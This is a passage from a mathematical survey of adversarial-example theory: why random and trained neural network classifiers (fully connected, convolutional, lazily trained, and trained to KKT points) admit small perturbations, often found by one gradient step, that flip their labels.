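To apply the lemma, one needs the sizes of the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues estimate all three for a network with n hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x).

The function ψ is the activation, the signs aᵢ are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the entries of each wᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The input has norm √d, so each wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian Z.

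The random signs cancel the cross terms in f(x)² on average, so the mean of f(x)² equals the mean of ψ(Z)². The output f(x) is therefore of order 1.

The gradient is (1/√n) Σ aᵢψ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ. The vectors wᵢ have length close to 1, so by the same cancellation the average squared length of the gradient is about the average of ψ′(Z)², which is also of order 1.

**Hessian.** The curvature of f in a fixed unit direction u is

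(1/√n) Σ aᵢψ″(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·u)².

Each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d, and the random signs make the sum grow only like √n, so the curvature along u is about 1/d. The norm of the Hessian is the largest curvature over all directions. A grid that covers these directions has a number of points exponential in d, and the largest of that many roughly Gaussian values is about √d times their typical size. The Hessian norm is therefore about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. If the network has fewer than d hidden neurons, a further term of about 1/√n dominates.

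A second grid, over positions, extends the Hessian estimate to a ball around x. Moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, which is small compared with the gradient's length when r is much smaller than √d, the norm of the input. When d = 10,000, the input has norm 100, the label flips after a distance of order 1, and the gradient changes by about 1% over that distance. The function is therefore essentially linear at this "mesoscopic" scale, as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed for trained networks, although it may be very complicated at distances comparable to ‖x‖, which Bubeck and colleagues call the macroscopic scale.

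The theorem covers any non-constant activation that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative. One gradient step of length at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)) flips the label with probability at least 1 − γ, if the width n is at least a constant times log³(1/γ) and d is at least a constant times log(n/γ)·log(1/γ). The width may therefore grow almost exponentially with d, whereas Daniely and Schacham require it to be a vanishing fraction of d.

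### The Euler error of the attack

The same estimates also bound the distance between gradient descent and the flow in this attack. If the gradient has length at most M and the Hessian has norm at most L, then by the general bound for Euler's method, gradient descent is within ½Mη(e^{LT} − 1) of the flow at time T. Here M is of order 1, L is about 1/√d, and the flow crosses the boundary in constant time T. LT is therefore small, and the bound is about ½MLTη, which is of order η/√d.

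Even a step of order 1 is therefore accurate. With d = 10,000, M = 1, T = 1 and L = 0.01, a single step of size 1 ends within about 0.005 of the flow, after both have moved a distance of about 1. The exponential factor that can require very small steps in other problems has little effect here because the flow is short and the curvature is low.

This bound is a deduction from the estimates of Bubeck and colleagues, who do not state it themselves. It holds only for smooth activations, because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly. For ReLU networks, near-linearity still gives the weaker bound derived earlier.

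### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

For a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when neurons switch on or off. Moving a distance r at right angles to x turns the input by an angle of about r/√d. A neuron switches if its boundary lies within that angle, which happens with probability about r/(π√d). When d = 10,000 and r = 1, about 0.3% of the neurons switch. Their contributions have random signs, so the gradient changes by about √0.0032, or 0.056. The gradient has length about 0.71, so the change is about 8%.

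This calculation applies to one displacement chosen in advance, but the attacker's step depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change over all displacements at once, again using a grid over the ball. The gradient hardly changes between neighbouring grid points if the activation is smooth, but with ReLUs it can jump, however fine the grid. These jumps are the difficulty at what they call the microscopic scale.

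Bubeck and colleagues solve it by counting the neurons that can switch. In d dimensions, the boundaries of about d neurons can meet at a single point, so a tiny movement might switch that many. With a fine enough grid, they show that at most 4d neurons can switch near any grid point. Any group of 4d neurons contributes at most about √(d/n) to the gradient, up to a logarithmic factor. This is small if n is at least a large constant times d·log²d, which is the lower limit on the width in their ReLU theorem. The upper limit is about exp(d^0.24), and they say a small change to the proof allows exp(d^s) for any s below ½.

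With the proof's explicit constants, the bound on how much the gradient changes within distance 1 of the input is larger than the gradient itself unless d exceeds about 10²⁰. In experiments, a single step worked on much smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width, and random inputs of norm √d, and searched for the smallest step size below 20 that flipped the label. They tested 10,000 combinations of network and input in each setting. With one hidden layer and both d and the width above 50, a single step succeeded every time. The smallest successful step size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and the width grew. Deeper networks behaved the same way, but d and the width had to be larger before every attempt succeeded.

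For ReLU networks, the direction v = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ, which does not depend on the input, can replace the gradient. About half the neurons are active at any input, so v·∇f(x) is close to ½, while v has length about 1 and the gradient about 0.71. The angle between them is therefore about 45 degrees, and a perturbation along v has to be about √2 times as long as one along the gradient for the same effect. Bubeck and colleagues connect this with the "universal" perturbations found in practice, which fool a network on many different inputs.

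### Deeper ReLU networks

Bartlett and colleagues extend the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Let ℓ be the number of hidden layers, and let H_i(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer i that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive one. In this notation, the earlier product formula for the gradient becomes

∇f(x) = W_{ℓ+1} H_ℓ(x) W_ℓ ⋯ H₁(x) W₁.

Which neurons are active depends on the weights, so this product is hard to analyse directly. Bartlett and colleagues remove the dependence with a symmetry argument. Changing the sign of all the weights into a neuron leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses whether the neuron is active. The product therefore has the same distribution as it would if independent fair coin flips decided which neurons are active.

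It follows that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is the size of the component of x along a random direction, typically about ‖x‖/√d. This ratio is the distance to the boundary under a linear approximation. If the gradient is not zero, the ratio has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, whatever the depth and widths. It remains to show that the linear approximation is accurate over this distance.

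To do so, Bartlett and colleagues compare the gradients at x and at a nearby point y one layer at a time. With two hidden layers, and with H_i and H_i′ for the active neurons at x and y, the difference is

∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = W₃H₂W₂(H₁ − H₁′)W₁ + W₃(H₂ − H₂′)W₂H₁′W₁.

Each term contains the change in the active neurons of one layer. The layers before it use the active neurons at y, and the layers after it use those at x. The general formula has one such term for each hidden layer.

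The proof bounds a term differently depending on the width of its layer. In a relatively narrow layer, only a small fraction of the neurons can switch within the ball, as in Daniely and Schacham's proof. The vector arriving from the output side has a random direction, so it is spread evenly over the layer, and the neurons that switch account for only a small part of its length. For a much wider layer, the proof generalises the grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues.

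In a network with narrow layers, Bartlett and colleagues place the grid at the narrowest earlier layer, which they call the bottleneck, instead of over the input ball. A grid over the ball would have a number of points exponential in d, while the probability that an estimate fails at one point is exponentially small only in the width of the layer. If the layer has far fewer than d neurons, the estimate could fail at some grid point. Later layers depend on the input only through the bottleneck's output. The image of the ball there has at most as many dimensions as the bottleneck has neurons, so the grid needs correspondingly fewer points. The layers between one bottleneck and the next are at least as wide as the first bottleneck, so their estimates hold at every grid point. The proof starts a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than all the earlier ones.

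The resulting theorem allows layers to grow, shrink or keep the same width. The smallest width, counting the input, must be at least a power of the logarithm of the largest, so it is enough that all widths are powers of d. With probability at least 1 − δ, a gradient step of length at most

C^ℓ ‖x‖√(log(1/δ)/d)

flips the label, where C is a constant, and the output at the new point is at least as large in absolute value as before. (The written proof takes a step longer than this by a factor of log d, but a step without that factor is enough, because the starting output is also bounded.)

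Like the earlier theorems, this one describes a limit. The proof requires the smallest width to be at least (C log d_max)^(240ℓ), where d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, the width would have to be about 10⁷⁸⁰.

### Very deep networks

Some limit on depth is needed to guarantee adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues consider random ReLU networks with ℓ ≥ d³ hidden layers, all of the same width, which is between (ℓd)²⁰ and e^{√ℓ}. With probability at least 0.9, the outputs at any two inputs of equal norm differ by at most a constant times √(log d/d), relative to their size. For large d this bound is less than 1, so every input has the same label and there are no adversarial examples.

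The network becomes nearly constant because each random ReLU layer makes its inputs more alike. If two vectors enter a very wide layer at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between the outputs is

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

If two vectors are perpendicular, the angle θ between them is about 71 degrees after the first layer. When θ is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so after ℓ layers the angle is about 3π/ℓ radians, or roughly half a degree after 1,000 layers.

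This cannot be detected from the gradient at x. Its direction is still uniformly random, so |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is still about ‖x‖/√d, and a linear approximation predicts a boundary at that distance. But none exists, because the gradient changes direction within a much shorter distance, so the rises and falls of f largely cancel. A large gradient at x is therefore evidence of a nearby adversarial example only if the gradient stays roughly the same over the distance to be covered.

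Montanari and Wu describe the example as having exponential depth, although the theorem requires only d³ layers. They also note that the example is unusual in giving every input the same label. If a deep network gives each label to a fixed fraction of the inputs, then by isoperimetry most inputs have an adversarial example nearby. They leave open whether a single gradient step would find it, and expect this to become harder as depth makes the function rougher. It is also unknown how vulnerability changes between constant depth and depth d³.

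### Networks of any width

The 2021 theorems do not cover exponentially wide networks. Bubeck and colleagues thought this case might be fundamentally different, because a random network of infinite width is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Montanari and Wu found the limit on width puzzling. Very wide networks generalise about as well as moderately wide ones, so there was little reason to expect them to be more robust.

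A single step stays on one straight line, so the proof only has to show that f is nearly linear along that line, not in a whole ball. This removes the need for a grid, and the width no longer has to be small compared with the exponential of d. The difficulty is that the line's direction, the gradient, depends on the same weights as f.

Montanari and Wu resolve this by conditioning. In a network with one hidden layer, let W be the matrix with rows wᵢ. The gradient at x depends on the neurons' slopes σ′ there, and those depend on W only through Wx. Once Wx is fixed, the part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is still Gaussian and independent of Wx, so they can treat it as newly drawn. Repeating this argument gives the distribution of each neuron's input after the step.

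Let zᵢ = wᵢ·x, and let the output weights aᵢ be Gaussian with variance 1/n. A step of size η that lowers the margin changes zᵢ in three ways:

- Neuron i's own term in the gradient shifts zᵢ by about −yηaᵢσ′(zᵢ), which is of order η/√n.
- The other neurons' terms add a random shift of order η/√d.
- The component of the gradient along x rescales zᵢ by a factor that differs from 1 by about η/d.

All three changes vanish as n and d grow. The random shifts largely cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons. The shifts from the neurons' own terms all lower the margin, by a total of about η Σ aᵢ²σ′(zᵢ)², which approaches η times the average of σ′(Z)² for a standard Gaussian Z. The attack succeeds because these shifts, though each is tiny, add up to a change of order 1 in the margin.

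For a ReLU network, the average of σ′(Z)² is ½, and the output at x is approximately Gaussian with variance ½. In the limit, a step of length √2 therefore flips the label with probability 84%, and a step of length 2√2 with probability 99.5%. These lengths do not depend on the norm of the input, √d. No fixed length flips the label with probability tending to 1, because the starting margin has a positive limiting probability of exceeding any fixed value, but a length that grows without bound does, however slowly it grows.

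The theorem holds for any fixed depth, and its only condition on d and the hidden widths is that they all tend to infinity. The activation must be continuous and not constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. Near-linearity along the gradient comes from averaging over many neurons, not from a smooth activation, since ReLU and many functions with steeper kinks also meet these conditions.

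To reach this generality, Montanari and Wu's main proof uses a central limit theorem with no explicit rate, so their main result gives no explicit success rate. They prove a second theorem, for Lipschitz activations and one hidden layer, whose failure probability contains terms that shrink like d^{−1/4} and n^{−1/4}.

For activations other than ReLU, the norm of the input matters. For example, if σ(z) = max(0, z − 1) and ‖x‖ is much smaller than √d, all the zᵢ are close to zero, where σ is flat, so the output is zero and no small perturbation changes it. The theorem therefore assumes that ‖x‖ = √d, although its proof works for any constant multiple of √d.

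### Convolutional networks: existence

None of the proofs for fully connected networks carries over directly to convolutional networks, because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across positions. Suppose an image has P positions and each position has K numbers, called channels, so the input has PK coordinates.

Daniely avoids analysing the matrix by applying the same rotation to the vector of K channel values at every position. Because the first layer has Gaussian weights, this does not change the distribution of the random network, so a random network on a fixed input behaves like a fixed network on a randomly rotated input. If each label belongs to a substantial fraction of the rotated inputs, then by an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, almost every rotated input is close to inputs with both labels. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues needed data spread out over a sphere,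 but here a single input is enough because the random weights provide the spread.

If the activations are odd functions, such as tanh, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. When K is even, this sign flip is a rotation, so each label belongs to half of the rotated inputs. There can then be any number of layers after the first, with any widths and weights, as long as they are independent of the first.

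For ReLU networks, Daniely has to prove the balance between the labels. He takes about √(log K) random rotations of the input and shows that the last hidden layer keeps them well apart. The random output weights then almost certainly give positive outputs for some rotations and negative outputs for others. This shows that each label belongs to at least 1/log K of the rotated inputs. The argument requires a fixed depth, which is consistent with networks of depth d³ being nearly constant. It also requires many more channels than the logarithm of the input size.

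The theorem guarantees a perturbation of length at most about ‖x‖/√K, or log K times that for ReLU networks. For fully connected networks, K is the whole input dimension, so the bound matches the earlier results when the activations are odd. For images, the bound can be much weaker. With K = 64 channels and P = 1,024 positions, a bound based on the whole input dimension would be ‖x‖/√(PK) = ‖x‖/256, but the theorem gives ‖x‖/8 in the worst case and ‖x‖/64 for a typical input. These figures omit a constant, which is about 11 for odd activations and 95% confidence. Including it makes the worst-case bound larger than the length of the input. The proof also does not show how to find the perturbation.

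### Convolutional networks: finding the perturbation

Daniely and Mehalel obtain both the shorter distance and a search method. They study networks with a fixed number of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected output layer, on inputs whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. In three lemmas, they prove that the bounds used earlier each hold with high probability: the starting margin is at most a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within distance 2a/C of x. Under these bounds, as already shown, a gradient flow of length 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which flips the label.

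The same three bounds also imply that a single step makes the margin negative. With A = 2a in the one-step lemma, the step has length at most 2a/C and ρ is at most 1/3, so the margin falls by at least (1 − 1/3)·2a = 4a/3 and ends at −a/3 or below. Daniely and Mehalel reach the same bound with the mean value theorem. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, ‖x‖ is about √(PK), and the constant length 2a/C is of order ‖x‖/√(PK).

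The third lemma establishes near-linearity. Moving the input a constant distance changes the slopes of all the neurons' activations, taken together, by a bounded amount in ℓ2 norm. The gradient signal from the output is spread over so many neurons that each receives very little of it. The change in the gradient is at most a constant times the largest share, which goes to zero as the number of positions grows.

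This step requires that no convolutional layer stretches a vector by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Daniely and Mehalel use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies. A convolution treats a pattern the same way at every position, so it doesn't mix frequencies. The layer's matrix therefore separates into at most P small blocks, each with at most 2K input dimensions, and standard estimates for random matrices apply to each block. These estimates must hold for all the blocks at once, which is why the number of channels must be at least a constant times log P.

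The activation must be twice continuously differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. It must also be zero at zero, and for every r its slope must be bounded away from zero at at least one of r and −r. No layer may have more channels than there are positions. The general set-up uses an unspecified constant to limit how fast the number of channels can grow, but the proof of the attack only requires that the number at most doubles from one layer to the next.

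The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 0.95, but its constants are again very loose. For two convolutional layers with a shifted softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the constants are a = 10 and C ≈ 0.0001, so the guaranteed step has length about 190,000. This step is shorter than the input only if the input has more than about 35 billion coordinates.

### The 2020 conjectures

The table compares the conditions of these theorems. Here d is the total number of input coordinates, K is the number of input channels, and the sizes omit constants.

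| Source | Architecture | Width condition | Perturbation size | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24) | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
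| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth | Smallest width at least a power of the logarithm of the largest | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activation, fixed depth | All widths tend to infinity, at any rate | ‖x‖/√d times any factor that tends to infinity | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Random convolutional layer, then any layers, odd activations | None | At most ‖x‖/√K | None |
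| Daniely | Convolutional ReLU, fixed depth | Many more channels than log d | At most ‖x‖·log K/√K | None |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Channels at most double per layer | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham conjectured in 2020 that their theorem does not need shrinking layers. For fully connected networks of fixed depth, later work has confirmed that small perturbations exist without this condition and that a gradient method can find them. Bubeck and colleagues left gaps at widths close to d and at exponential widths. Bartlett and colleagues closed the first, and Montanari and Wu closed the second.

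The results are slightly less complete for gradient flow than for a single step. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every gradient in a ball around x stays close to ∇f(x), so the flow cannot stall there, even at a kink, and it flips the label as the single step does. Montanari and Wu control the function only along a straight line, and the flow may bend away from that line, so their theorem does not show that the flow succeeds in exponentially wide ReLU networks.

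The second conjecture, for convolutional networks, is only partly settled. Daniely proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth have adversarial examples, but the proof does not reach the distance ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Mehalel reach that distance with a gradient step for smooth activations. They expect similar ideas to work for ReLU, but nobody has yet proved that a gradient method finds the perturbation in that case.

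## Trained networks: theory and experiment

The proofs for random networks assume that the weights are independent of the input and of one another, which is no longer true after training. Experiments can still test whether gradient descent finds perturbations of the predicted size in trained networks. Theorists have also proved results for two extremes, training that hardly changes the weights and training that continues forever.

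### Odd and even digits

Daniely and Schacham trained ReLU networks with depths from 2 to 8 and 100 neurons in every hidden layer to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Every image had norm 28, so ‖x‖/√d was 1. They then ran gradient descent on the input, starting from 1,000 sampled images, and for most of these it found an adversarial perturbation a few units long.

Three units would be about 11% of an image's norm. In a random ReLU network, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary has a median of about 0.67 units, so the trained networks were probably harder to fool than random ones, though not by a large factor. The measured distances are only upper limits, since descent may not find the nearest boundary point. The experiment also did not test whether the networks were nearly linear along the descent path.

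### Training that hardly moves the weights

A very wide network can fit its data even though each neuron moves only slightly, because the small changes add up in the output. Theorists call this lazy training. In 2022, Wang, Ullah and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that such networks are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as random networks are. They study the ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues, with n hidden neurons, but with inputs of norm 1. Each neuron's weight vector wᵢ starts with independent standard Gaussian entries, and the random output signs stay fixed. They count training as lazy if every wᵢ ends within C₀/√n of its starting point, where C₀ is a constant.

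For d = 784, n = 100,000 and C₀ = 1, each wᵢ starts with a length of about 28 and may move by only 0.003. If the movements of all the neurons' weights shift the output in the same direction, the output can still change by 1, which is more than its typical starting size, so training can determine the labels. The input gradient starts with a length of about 20, and the movement of the weights directly adds at most 1 to it. Training can also switch neurons on or off at x, but with 99% probability at most about 800 of the 100,000 are close enough to their threshold to switch.

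After lazy training, the output therefore still has constant size, the gradient still has length at least √d/4, and near x the gradient changes by much less than its length. These are the conditions of the one-step lemma, so a single gradient step of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d flips the label.

For any input fixed in advance, this holds with high probability for all lazy networks at once, regardless of the training data and algorithm. This includes networks trained on attacked inputs, provided their weights stay within the limit. The result also extends to rescaled copies of lazy networks, since rescaling doesn't change the labels they give.

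The theorem requires the width to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For d = 784, the lower bound is about 8.8 million and the upper bound is about 141 times the constant. If the unspecified constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about three million.

In experiments, the predicted scaling appeared at much smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to separate the digits 0 and 1, resizing the images to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if any neuron moved further than the limit, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the shortest gradient step that flipped the label shrank roughly as 1/√d.

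The perturbations had to be longer when the weights could move further. Networks trained on attacked inputs withstood a PGD attack with a budget of 0.2 when their weights were allowed to move by more than about 25/√n. The theorem is therefore partly a criticism of lazy training as a model. It explains why networks close to their random start are vulnerable, but the experiments suggest that this explanation need not apply to networks whose weights move further.

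### Where gradient flow takes the weights

Lazy training eventually ends if a network classifies all its training data correctly, because gradient flow on the logistic loss then makes the weights grow without limit and leave any fixed region around their initial values. Lyu and Li describe where the weights go.

Their result covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, as in a ReLU network with L layers and no added constants. Let qᵢ = yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) be the margin of training example i, and let

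h(θ) = Σ e^{−qᵢ}

be the training loss. This exponential loss is simpler than the logistic loss and leads to the same conclusions. Suppose that h falls below 1 at some time, which implies that every qᵢ is positive. From then on, the smoothed normalised margin

γ = log(1/h) / ‖θ‖^L

never decreases. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a short proof, which starts from the chain rule:

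d/dt log γ = ‖∇h‖² / (h log(1/h)) − L · d/dt log‖θ‖.

The norm ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most ‖∇h‖, so the subtracted term is at most L‖∇h‖/‖θ‖. For the other term, homogeneity gives θ·∇qᵢ = Lqᵢ, and therefore

−θ·∇h = L Σ qᵢe^{−qᵢ} ≥ L h log(1/h).

The inequality holds because no e^{−qᵢ} exceeds h, so every qᵢ is at least log(1/h). The left side is at most ‖θ‖‖∇h‖. The first term in the derivative of log γ is therefore at least L‖∇h‖/‖θ‖, which is at least as large as the subtracted term.

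As the flow continues, the loss goes to zero and the direction θ/‖θ‖ approaches solutions, in a weak sense, of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

Finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest normalised margin. The flow is only certain to approach a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which satisfies the constraints and

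θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇_θ f(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless qᵢ = 1.

This condition is consistent with how the loss behaves late in training. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^{−qᵢ}, where qᵢ is its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate, and the weights align with the sum of those examples' gradients as they grow. Being a KKT point is necessary for a solution to be optimal, but for a nonlinear network it is not sufficient.

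Lyu and Li expected this process to improve robustness because the normalised margin appears in a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. They observed noticeably larger ℓ2 distances after longer training, on both training and test images. The process was slow with a constant step size. After 10,000 passes through MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was only about 0.00018. It reached about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell.

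### A larger margin with a closer boundary

A lower bound can rise while the distance itself stays small. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for some datasets, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network is fragile although a robust network with the same architecture fits the data. They use hidden neurons with added constants bⱼ, called biases:

f(x) = Σ vⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

In one case, the data are 784 perpendicular inputs of norm 28 in 784 dimensions, one along each coordinate axis, with half in each class. Each input has one neuron assigned to it, with vⱼ = yⱼ.

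The robust network has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/784 and bⱼ = −1. Its neuron j receives the value 1 at xⱼ and −1 at every other example, so exactly one neuron is active at each example. A perturbation shorter than 14 cannot switch that neuron off or another one on, so it cannot change the label.

The other network has wⱼ = xⱼ/784 and no biases. It also gives every example a margin of exactly 1, but its squared weight norm is 785, compared with 1,572 for the robust network, so its normalised margin is about twice as large. However, at each example, every neuron except that example's own is exactly at its kink. If an attacker adds a little of all 392 examples with the opposite label, all their neurons become active and their effects add up. A perturbation of length about 1.4 then reaches the boundary, a tenth of the distance needed for the robust network.

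A gradient attack could miss this perturbation. If the slope of the ReLU at its kink is set to 0, only neuron j contributes to the gradient at xⱼ. Gradient descent then shrinks the input along its own axis, and the output reaches zero only after a distance of 28 and never changes sign. After a tiny random change to the starting point, about half of the 392 opposing neurons are active, and descent flips the label after a distance of about 2. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues proves that a short perturbation exists, but not that gradient flow over the input finds it.

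### Why the KKT points are fragile

The theorem concerns m training examples of norm √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. The data must be nearly orthogonal, in the sense that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

and each label must belong to at least a fraction c of the examples. The adversarial perturbation has the direction of

S = Σ yᵢxᵢ,

the sum of all the training examples with their labels as signs. Subtracting a suitable multiple ηS flips the label of every positive example, and adding it flips every negative one. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c, for a network of any width. A robust network, by contrast, can withstand perturbations proportional to √d, as long as it has at least m neurons.

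The proof applies the KKT condition to one neuron at a time. Writing sᵢⱼ for the slope of neuron j's ReLU at example i, the condition gives

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Every neuron's weight vector is thus a combination of training examples. Taking its inner product with S gives

wⱼ·S = vⱼ Σ λᵢsᵢⱼ(yᵢxᵢ·S).

Each bracket is at least d − mp, since an example's inner product with itself is d and its inner products with the others total at most mp in absolute value. The condition on m makes d − mp positive, so for every neuron, wⱼ·S is zero or has the same sign as vⱼ. Moving against S therefore never raises the input of a neuron that increases the output or lowers the input of one that decreases it.

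Three further steps complete the proof for a positive example:

- All the examples have a margin of exactly 1. If one had a larger margin, its λᵢ would be zero, and its output could come only from its weak correlations with other examples. Some other example would then need such a large coefficient that its own margin would exceed 1, which would force that coefficient to be zero.
- Some neurons that push the output down may be inactive at the start. The KKT condition limits how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short first movement against S brings all of them to their thresholds.
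- Any further movement against S increases their outputs. Their total response has a lower bound, because the negative examples could not have reached a margin of 1 without these neurons. A movement of the stated length therefore lowers the output from 1 to −1.

For 260 perpendicular examples in 784 dimensions, split equally between the labels, the bounds in the proof imply that every example has a perturbation of at most about 4.6 units that changes the network's label. The robust construction withstands any perturbation shorter than 14 units.

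The near-orthogonality condition severely limits how many examples the theorem covers. Inner products between random inputs are of order √d, so the allowed number of random examples grows only like √d, up to a logarithmic factor. In 784 dimensions, that number is about five. A corollary applies to datasets of any size if the examples with a margin of exactly 1 satisfy the same conditions. However, it guarantees perturbations only for those examples, and their number is hard to know before training.

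Vardi and colleagues consider the condition on m a product of their proof technique, and they tested larger datasets. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on random inputs with random labels until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, using up to d^1.5 examples and values of d from 100 to 1,000. In the larger datasets, at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest one. A single perturbation along S, built from these examples and much shorter than √d, flipped all of their labels. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The experiments support the conjecture that the condition can be relaxed considerably, at least for random data.

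### Clusters, test examples and other activations

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the theorem from training examples to test examples, and to datasets with many more examples than dimensions. Their inputs come from k clusters with centres of norm √d, and all the points in a cluster share a label. Only the centres need to be nearly orthogonal, so the number of clusters is limited but the number of examples can be large.

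With high probability over a training set of at least k·ln²d examples, every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately. But a perturbation equal to a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each signed by its label, flips the classification of almost all of them. If a fixed fraction of the clusters has each label, this perturbation has length at most a constant times √(d/k). A robust network with one neuron for each cluster typically withstands perturbations of length √d/8. As the clusters shrink to points, the theorem reduces to that of Vardi and colleagues.

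Near any given input, the robust network is sensitive to only one cluster's direction, whereas a KKT network is sensitive to all k directions, as a linear classifier built from the centres would be. The effects of changes in these directions add up. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it fools every network that training might reach. Frei and colleagues link this to universal perturbations and to the transfer of perturbations between networks.

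They also defend the choice of idealised data. Training can be blamed for adversarial examples only if the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, as they are with separated clusters. When the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust, so the data do not make the vulnerability unavoidable. However, the theorem describes very high dimensions. With the widest clusters it allows and just two perpendicular centres, its assumptions require d to be at least about 1.4 million.

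*Feature Averaging* (2024), which attributes non-robustness to an implicit bias of gradient descent, studies similar data with exactly perpendicular centres.

Whether gradient flow over the weights produces a fragile network depends on the activation function. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds a robust classifier for clustered data when the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU in place of the standard one.

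Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) consider data confined to a low-dimensional linear subspace. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of that vector perpendicular to the subspace. In those directions a trained two-layer network keeps its random starting weights, which an attacker can exploit. This mechanism does not depend on lazy training or on the limit of infinite time. It weakens as the learned part of the weights grows, but by Lyu and Li's rate the weight norm of a two-layer network grows only as √(log t).

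### How long the limit takes

All the KKT results describe the end of an infinite training run. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculate how slowly training approaches that end in a case small enough to solve. Their network has one input and two neurons,

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

and it has to give −1 a negative label and +1 a positive one. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Gradient flow over the weights converges to it once the average exponential loss has fallen below ½.

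Late in training, each neuron responds to only one of the two examples, and the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows like ln t, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins increase. The distance from the optimal boundary is therefore of order 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate for gradient descent with any fixed step size up to 0.5, from almost every starting point with a low enough loss.

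The error is roughly a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of steps. With a standard random initialisation, the constant exceeds 1 in about 10% of the runs that learn the task. In such a run, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

The slow rate weakens the hope that longer training will make networks robust, but it also raises doubts about theorems that use the limit to prove fragility. This objection applies only partly to the theorem of Vardi and colleagues. At a KKT point the perturbation moves the output from 1 to −1, a large enough change that a network whose weights point in nearly the same direction is fragile too. Gradient flow therefore produces a fragile network after some finite time. However, the theorem gives no estimate of that time, and the experiments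 reached very low losses only by steadily increasing the step size. Ordinary training also uses steps too large to follow the flow closely.

### Other ways of training

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether another optimisation method would favour robust networks. Tsilivis and colleagues provide a starting point by extending Lyu and Li's result to steepest descent in any norm. This norm measures the weights and their movement, not the perturbation of an input. The proof that the smoothed margin never decreases still works if the gradient is measured in the dual norm. The limiting directions are KKT points of the same problem, with the chosen norm replacing the Euclidean norm.

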